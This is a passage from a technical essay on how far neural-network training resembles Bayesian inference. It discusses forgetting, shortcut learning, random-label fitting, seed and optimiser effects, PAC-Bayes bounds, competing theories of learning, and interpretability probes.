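Here $L_2$ is the loss on the second task, $F_i$ estimates how precisely the first task determines weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With this change, networks retained much more of what they had learned when trained on altered images of digits and on a series of Atari games. Making training more Bayesian reduced forgetting. This supports the diagnosis, but it also confirms that standard training leaves out an important part of the Bayesian calculation.

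A model that performs poorly on an old task may still have the information it learned. Zheng and colleagues (2025) reported that when language models learn tasks one after another, much of the apparent loss comes from a change in how they respond to the old task, and a little further training can restore their performance. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that how much a model forgets closely tracks how far its outputs on the new task have moved from those of the original model. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, moved the outputs less and caused less forgetting than training on supplied answers.

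### Shortcuts

Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, imagine someone using pictures to learn the foreign word for "fire truck". Every picture of a fire truck contains a small blue line, and no other picture does. The word could mean a fire truck, a blue line or any line. An ideal learner would keep all three possibilities in mind and be unsure whether the word applies to a truck without a line. Networks instead tend to settle on the easiest cue. In a standard test, they learn to tell water birds from land birds partly by the background, and then misclassify water birds on land.

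Neural networks can prefer a simpler cue even when another cue is better. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes how Shah and colleagues gave networks two cues, one that needed only a straight boundary between the classes and one that needed several boundaries. The networks preferred the first even when the second separated the classes by a wider margin. Shah and colleagues also reported in 2020 that this preference could persist when the simpler cue predicted the labels less well.

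Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make the best case that this is reasonable. They imagine someone sending the labels of $N$ examples as a compressed file. The file has to contain a rule $p$, which takes $L(p)$ bits to describe, and then corrections, which take an average of $H(p)$ bits per label. The total is

$$L(p) + N\,H(p).$$

Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and then 0.5 bits to encode each label, while a rule based on shape takes 2,100 bits and then 0.3 bits per label. A file containing the rule and the encoded labels is shorter with the colour rule up to $2{,}000/0.2 = 10{,}000$ examples, and shorter with the shape rule after that. Choosing the shortest file is the same as choosing the most probable rule given the labels, under a prior that gives each rule $p$ a probability of $2^{-L(p)}$, where $L(p)$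 is the rule's length in bits.

To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with extra cues. One was a colour that was easy to learn but unreliable. Another was a set of watermarks that predicted the label well but took many examples to learn. They varied how reliable and how complex the cues were, and calculated how much data an ideal compressor would see before switching from one cue to another. The networks switched at close to the predicted amounts of data, with a correlation of 0.976. They switched gradually, though, while the ideal compressor switches all at once.

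This agreement is impressive, but it partly follows from how they measured simplicity. They estimated a cue's description length from how quickly the same kind of network learns to use it when no other cue is available. By that measure, a parity of ten bits would count as extremely complex, although it can be described in a sentence. The experiment shows that which cue a network uses depends on how fast it learns each one and how well each predicts, but not that networks favor rules that are simple in some independent sense.

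The watermark experiment also shows that learning to rely on an unreliable cue can be correct inference. With enough data, the networks relied less on the shape of the digit and more on the watermarks, because the watermarks improved their predictions in training. The networks would do worse wherever the watermarks meant something else. An ideal Bayesian who assumed that future data would resemble the training data would make the same change, since the training data contain no evidence against it.

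A similar point applies to Thesing and colleagues' conjecture that networks learn "false structures" because these are simpler than the real ones. Their evidence includes classifiers that change their answer when someone alters a single pixel. But in 2019, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on photographs with tiny alterations and labels that looked wrong to people. These networks then classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that are unfamiliar to people but correlate with the classes in ordinary photographs.

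A preference that changes with the optimiser is harder to defend as a prior. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also revealed the label. When the two cues disagreed, a network trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, while one trained with Muon on the same images relied more on the pixel. Making the pixel brighter removed SGD's advantage. One could assign a different prior to each optimiser, but only after seeing the results.

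### Fitting random labels

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training photographs with random ones. Standard networks still learned to reproduce all 50,000 labels, about 166,000 bits of noise, but did no better than chance on new photographs. Someone who considered that the labels might be unrelated to the pictures would have concluded early on that they were unrelated, and would have given each class a 10% chance for every new photograph.

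Fitting noise is not in itself a failure of inference, however. The usual likelihood assumes that the training labels are correct, so a Bayesian who uses it with a flexible enough prior must fit them too. In 2020, Wilson and Izmailov showed that exact inference with a Gaussian process can also fit random labels. The probability that the model assigns to the whole set of labels falls as more of them become random, which is still a sign that something is wrong. Wilson (2025) argues more generally, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, that a very flexible model can fit noise and still generalise well from structured data if it has a mild preference for simple solutions.

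Data that mix structure with noise provide a better test. Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that networks learn correctly labelled examples before randomly labelled ones, so stopping training at the right moment captures much of the structure and little of the noise. If training continues until the network fits every label, the network does worse than Bayesian inference, which doesn't require anyone to choose when to stop. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment with 20% random labels, networks trained with SGD had more than twice the error of the Gaussian process.

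### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two training runs usually differ in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the seed. The classifiers' accuracy was almost identical on ordinary test images but varied far more on some kinds of distorted images. The researchers found similar variation in medical networks, including one that detects eye disease, which they tested on photographs from a type of camera absent from its training data. They called this underspecification, because the training data and the test score do not determine how a network will behave on other kinds of data.

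The differences can be large. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. On ordinary test sentences, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They also tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

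A seed can't change a posterior, but separate samples from the posterior would disagree where the data leave a question open, just as these networks do. Each network could then be a fair sample, and the mistake would be to treat one sample as the conclusion. Biderman and colleagues cite several results that fit this picture. Across seeds and sizes, networks often develop similar overall mechanisms in different neurons. Near the point where a general rule becomes learnable, runs fall into distinct clusters that generalise in different ways. For the simple statistics that Belrose and colleagues studied, which the data determine very precisely, the learning curves were almost the same for every seed.

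This defence requires networks to disagree wherever the data leave a question open, roughly in proportion to the posterior. Shortcuts are a problem for it. In the fire-truck example, a fair sample of networks would include some that recognised the truck and some that recognised the line, whereas in experiments like Shah and colleagues', nearly every run relies on the easy cue. A Bayesian with a strong enough prior for easy cues would do the same, but then agreement between seeds would reflect that prior and not the evidence. Comparing the answers of many trained networks is therefore a useful way to detect uncertainty, but it will miss cases where they have all taken the same shortcut.

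## What the evidence means for explaining neural networks

Trained networks often make nearly the same predictions as Bayesian inference would, although gradient training differs from it in many ways. The assumption that networks infer the structure behind their data is therefore partly true, but it could still be a bad guide to how they learn, because what a network learns also depends on its architecture, starting weights and optimiser, and on the order of the examples. Someone who assumes that a network infers what produced its data would expect the data alone to explain what it learns, and may mistake the ordinary effects of these other influences for malfunctions or mysteries.

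### One receipt, several prices

In a small example, a model has to learn the price of an apple, $a$, and of a pear, $p$, from a receipt that gives a total of 10 euros for three apples and one pear. The prices are latent variables, and one receipt is not enough to determine them. With the loss $\frac12(3a+p-10)^2$, gradient descent changes the apple price three times as fast as the pear price. Adam, a popular optimiser, changes both equally fast because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size.

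| Training | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, starting from 0 and 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Adam, starting from 0 and 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Gradient descent, starting from 0 and 10 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

All three models fit the receipt perfectly. A Bayesian with independent standard normal priors for the prices would estimate 3 euros for an apple and 1 euro for a pear, the same as gradient descent from zero. Gradient descent also turns many starting points drawn from that prior into an exact sample from the posterior, because it preserves the part of each starting point that the receipt does not determine. In this model, dependence on the starting weights is therefore compatible with inference.

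The answer's dependence on the optimiser is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks infer latent structure. Training with Adam from the same random starting points gives an average price of 2.50 euros for a pear. A prior that penalises only the higher of the two prices could make the answer Adam reaches from zero the most probable one. But anyone choosing that prior would have to base it on what Adam does, because nothing they know about fruit would suggest it.

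Even if a neural network infers the latent structure of its data, the data alone would not fully explain the network. Bayesian conclusions also depend on a prior, and a network's architecture acts partly like one. Unlike the architecture, the optimiser and the order of independent examples play no role in Bayes' rule.

The optimiser also matters in real networks. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained small networks on three versions of the handwritten digits in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They compared SGD, a variant of Adam, and Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how the weights interact. The network trained with Shampoo used fewer dimensions for its activations, even when the starting weights were identical. Shampoo also led to less forgetting of the earlier versions. They offer this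 as an illustration, not a systematic study. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports a similar effect on financial data, where the signal is weak. The optimiser could determine which function a network learned even when the test errors were statistically indistinguishable.

Other choices sometimes make little difference. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with quite different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The evidence may be mixed because the details of training matter most when the data fit more than one answer, as in the receipt example.

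The claim that these effects then seem mysterious also has mixed support. Subliminal learning, which depends on the student's starting weights, supports it. But a better-known puzzle, how networks with more weights than training examples avoid overfitting, did not come mainly from assuming that networks infer latent structure. It came largely from classical learning theory, which judged models by how much they could fit. The assumption also does less harm as a standard of comparison than as an explanation, because it helps researchers find departures from inference. For example, they needed a Bayesian standard to measure how heavily language models discount old coin flips.

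The argument mainly concerns inference by training. It barely affects inference in outputs, because a network can match the posterior predictive whatever process produced its weights. Rabinowitz's LSTM learned to do this through ordinary gradient training. The argument affects inference in representations more, because networks with equally good outputs can encode different variables depending on how they learned.

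### Wilson's reply

Wilson replies that networks' generalisation needs no special explanation. The main idea is a soft inductive bias, which favours some solutions without ruling out any. For example, a polynomial $\sum_j w_j x^j$ with many terms can be trained with a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ added to its loss. With $\gamma=2$, a weight on $x^{10}$ is penalised 1,024 times as much as a constant term of the same size. The model can still fit almost anything, but it uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty of this kind did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, whatever the amount of data.

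Wilson makes this precise with PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) A simple relative of these bounds, for error rates, is

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat R(h)$ is the error rate of network $h$ on $n$ training examples, and $R(h)$ is its expected error rate on new examples from the same source. $P(h)$ is the prior probability of $h$, chosen before seeing the data. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Full PAC-Bayes bounds cover a distribution over networks and replace $\log\frac{1}{P(h)}$ with the KL divergence of that distribution from the prior.

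One useful prior gives higher probability $P(h)$ to networks that compress into smaller files. For a file of $C$ bits, $\log\frac{1}{P(h)}$ is at most $C\log 2 + 2\log C$. Suppose a network trained on 50,000 examples compresses to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new data is then at most 24 percentage points above its training error. If storing the network takes a million 32-bit numbers instead, the limit is about 1,490 points above training error, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Wilson cites 2022 work in which Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network with millions of weights enough to prove that its error rate on the CIFAR-10 photographs was at most 16.6%.

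The bound also distinguishes learning from memorising. A network that reproduces 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels generally can't be compressed below the 166,000 bits of noise in those labels, so the formula adds more than 100 percentage points. A network that fits the real labels may be compressed much further, even if it has the same architecture and could have memorised the random ones.

However, the bound doesn't predict which structure a network will learn. Suppose one network recognises water birds by their shape and another by the water behind them. If they have the same training error and compress to the same size, they get the same bound. The guarantee covers only new photographs from the same source, where the background remains a good cue. The guarantee also holds for any optimiser and any prior chosen in advance, even a prior unrelated to how the network learned, so a tight bound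 isn't evidence that training updated that prior to a posterior.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, doubt that such bounds explain even good generalisation. They proved that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how the prior distributes its probability over training error. With 60,000 images of digits, one standard bound can guarantee an error of 1.5% only if the prior gives a probability of more than $5\times10^{-12}$ to predictors with a training error of at most 1.65%. That threshold is small, but it is far higher than the probability that random guessing would do that well, which is below $10^{-50{,}000}$. The prior must therefore already favour good predictors, and the bound does not explain why it does.

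Researchers often train such a prior on part of the data. In 13 of 14 published cases that Picard-Weibel and colleagues checked, using the rest of the data as an ordinary test set gave a better guarantee. They treat Lotfi and colleagues' bound differently because its prior used no training data, but they credit its success to compression rather than to PAC-Bayes.

Wilson also argues that networks don't need the optimiser's biases to generalise. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until they found networks with a low training loss, and these could generalise about as well as networks trained by SGD. This is compatible with Pascanu and colleagues' results, because even if most solutions that fit the data generalise well, the optimiser can still affect which of them a network learns. Wilson's reply therefore helps explain much of why networks generalise, but the original argument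 was also about what they learn. Wilson lists representation learning among the things that do set networks apart and remain poorly understood, and the question of latent structure is mostly about representation learning.

### Curves, skills, programs and mechanics

We can compare the predictions of the inference account with those of several other accounts of learning. The simplest treats a network as a curve fitted to pairs of inputs and outputs. Davis illustrates this account in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* with a system from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. An older algorithm kept a table with the value of every action in every state, but this is impractical when the state includes the exact position and speed of a ball. The researchers replaced the table with a network, which could give a state it had never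 seen values close to those of similar states.

On this account, anyone surprised by a network should look at its training data. The account is compatible with inference in outputs, since the card in the two-coin game is also a function from counter readings to forecasts. But Davis's slogan that "the model is the dataset" has the same fault as explaining networks by inference alone, since one receipt led to three models. A commenter on Davis's essay pointed out that networks fail to learn noisy sparse parity, which has a very short formula, yet can predict the shapes of proteins, for which decades of research found no simple rule. Without a measure of simplicity that explains both cases, we can't use curve fitting to predict what a network will do between its training examples.

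In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, Boaz Barak thinks training a modern network is more like teaching mathematics to a student than fitting a classical statistical model. With a classical model, mixing data from different sources should make learning harder, and changing the loss should change the result a great deal. But a student who also practises algebra gets no worse at calculus, and students with different textbooks end up with similar knowledge. In one experiment, Barak's group joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with labels, and performance barely dropped.

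A Bayesian would also benefit from mixed data if the sources shared latent variables, so this comparison is evidence against classical model fitting more than against inference. The analogy also fits poorly when training moves on to a new subject, because networks can forget an earlier task much more completely than a student who moves on to calculus forgets algebra. Barak does not define a skill formally, so the account can suggest which effects to look for but not how large they should be.

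Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, describes a view closer to inference, in which training does something like an efficient search for simple programs. Furman says many researchers at leading AI companies already believe this but rarely write it down in full. The network that adds numbers by combining angles on circles is a good example of such a program. The ideal version of the search is Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian inference in which each extra bit in a program's length halves its prior probability.

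Unlike that ideal, training often fails to find the short program for parity, probably because it has to build a solution through small changes that each reduce the loss. *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* illustrates this with two craters in the loss landscape that look the same near the bottom, only one of which has a valley leading into it. A posterior would give the two craters similar probabilities, but gradient descent would end up far more often in the one with the valley.

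Simon-Pepin Lehalleur, a researcher in singular learning theory, read the essay as implying that the path greatly affects the weights but has very little effect on the function. The 100 copies of BERT disagreed widely about sentences with reordered words, which suggests that the path can affect the function too.

Simon and colleagues want a "mechanics" of learning, which would predict measurable quantities from the architecture, data, loss and update rule. For the receipt, this approach gives every row of the table exactly. At larger scale, the theory has successfully shown how to adjust a network's settings as it gets wider so that the best learning rate stays almost the same. Developers can then tune the learning rate on a small network and use it for a large one. Bayes' rule could not have predicted this because it doesn't involve a learning rate.

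They accept Wilson's appeal to a bias towards simple functions as an important principle, but say that we still need to explain how training produces the bias. Their own theory can't yet explain this in general, and they list as an open problem whether networks minimise any precise kind of complexity. They also expect a mechanics to be too low-level to explain what a network's activations mean.

Mechanics and inference are competing explanations of training, but a trained network could perform inference even if mechanics explains its training. Simon and colleagues think it plausible that parts of networks solve inference tasks, and that they do so because of how training works. A theory of learning would then have to explain how training produces inference, among other results.

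### Finding variables that a network does not use

Assuming that a network infers the world's latent variables can mislead researchers who study its internals. They will train probes for those variables, and the probes may succeed even if the network doesn't use the information they detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses.

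In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) demonstrated the problem on the transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3. An ordinary linear probe recovered the belief states almost perfectly, but when they used the probe's directions to alter the encoded belief, the network's forecasts barely changed.

The formula for the probe's weights shows how this can happen. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations, the weight is

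$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of those activations, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe has $\lambda=0$. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, while another has a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. The ordinary probe gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 10. With $\lambda/n=0.1$, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01. On Mess3, 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight lay on a single direction with almost no variance.

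Adding a penalty made the probe's error about 40 times as large, but changing activations along the probe's directions now changed the network's forecasts mostly as Bayes' rule requires. So the network uses something close to the belief state, which supports the view that it performs inference in its representations. However, the penalised probe recovered a visibly distorted triangle, so the nearly perfect one from an ordinary probe probably overstates how accurately the network encodes the beliefs it uses.

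Testing a probe on new data does not always reveal the problem. On Mess3 sequences not used for fitting, the ordinary probe was still about ten times as accurate as the penalised one. Emneby and colleagues also probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years. They swapped two people's activations along the probe's direction and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the other person's. Swapping along the ordinary probe's direction did not reduce the error, while using a penalised probe reduced it by about half. In both experiments, they chose the strength of the penalty by how well changing the activations along the probe's direction worked, and they recommend this as general practice. However, they tested only one large model, and even the best directions gave only partial control.

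A researcher who expects particular variables can also miss the structure a network has encoded, for example by looking only for forces when the network has encoded elliptical orbits.

### Do labels make a model interpretable?

Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that describing a network as a probabilistic model would not by itself make it easier to understand. The example is a standard diagram from causal inference, in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram seems easy to interpret, but its mathematics does not depend on the labels. The same model could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If we replace the labels with random strings,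 we have to find out what each variable corresponds to in the world, just as we do with a neuron.

One commenter objected that a probabilistic model with five unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to understand than a network with 5,000, although neither would be easy if the model had a trillion parameters and the network a quadrillion. Another replied that flexible probabilistic models will generally need about as many parameters as networks, and that much smaller ones are enough only when people already understand the process well or the data are too noisy to support a more detailed model.

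Wentworth's argument seems too strong for measured variables. If a variable's values come from a rain gauge, the label "rain" identifies their source. But no instrument measures a latent variable directly, so its label depends on an interpretation. That interpretation can be uncertain. In the example of the two programs that painted grey squares, the images fit size and brightness no better than the rotated pair. A researcher who calls a direction in a network "the belief that coin A is in use" is making a similar interpretation.
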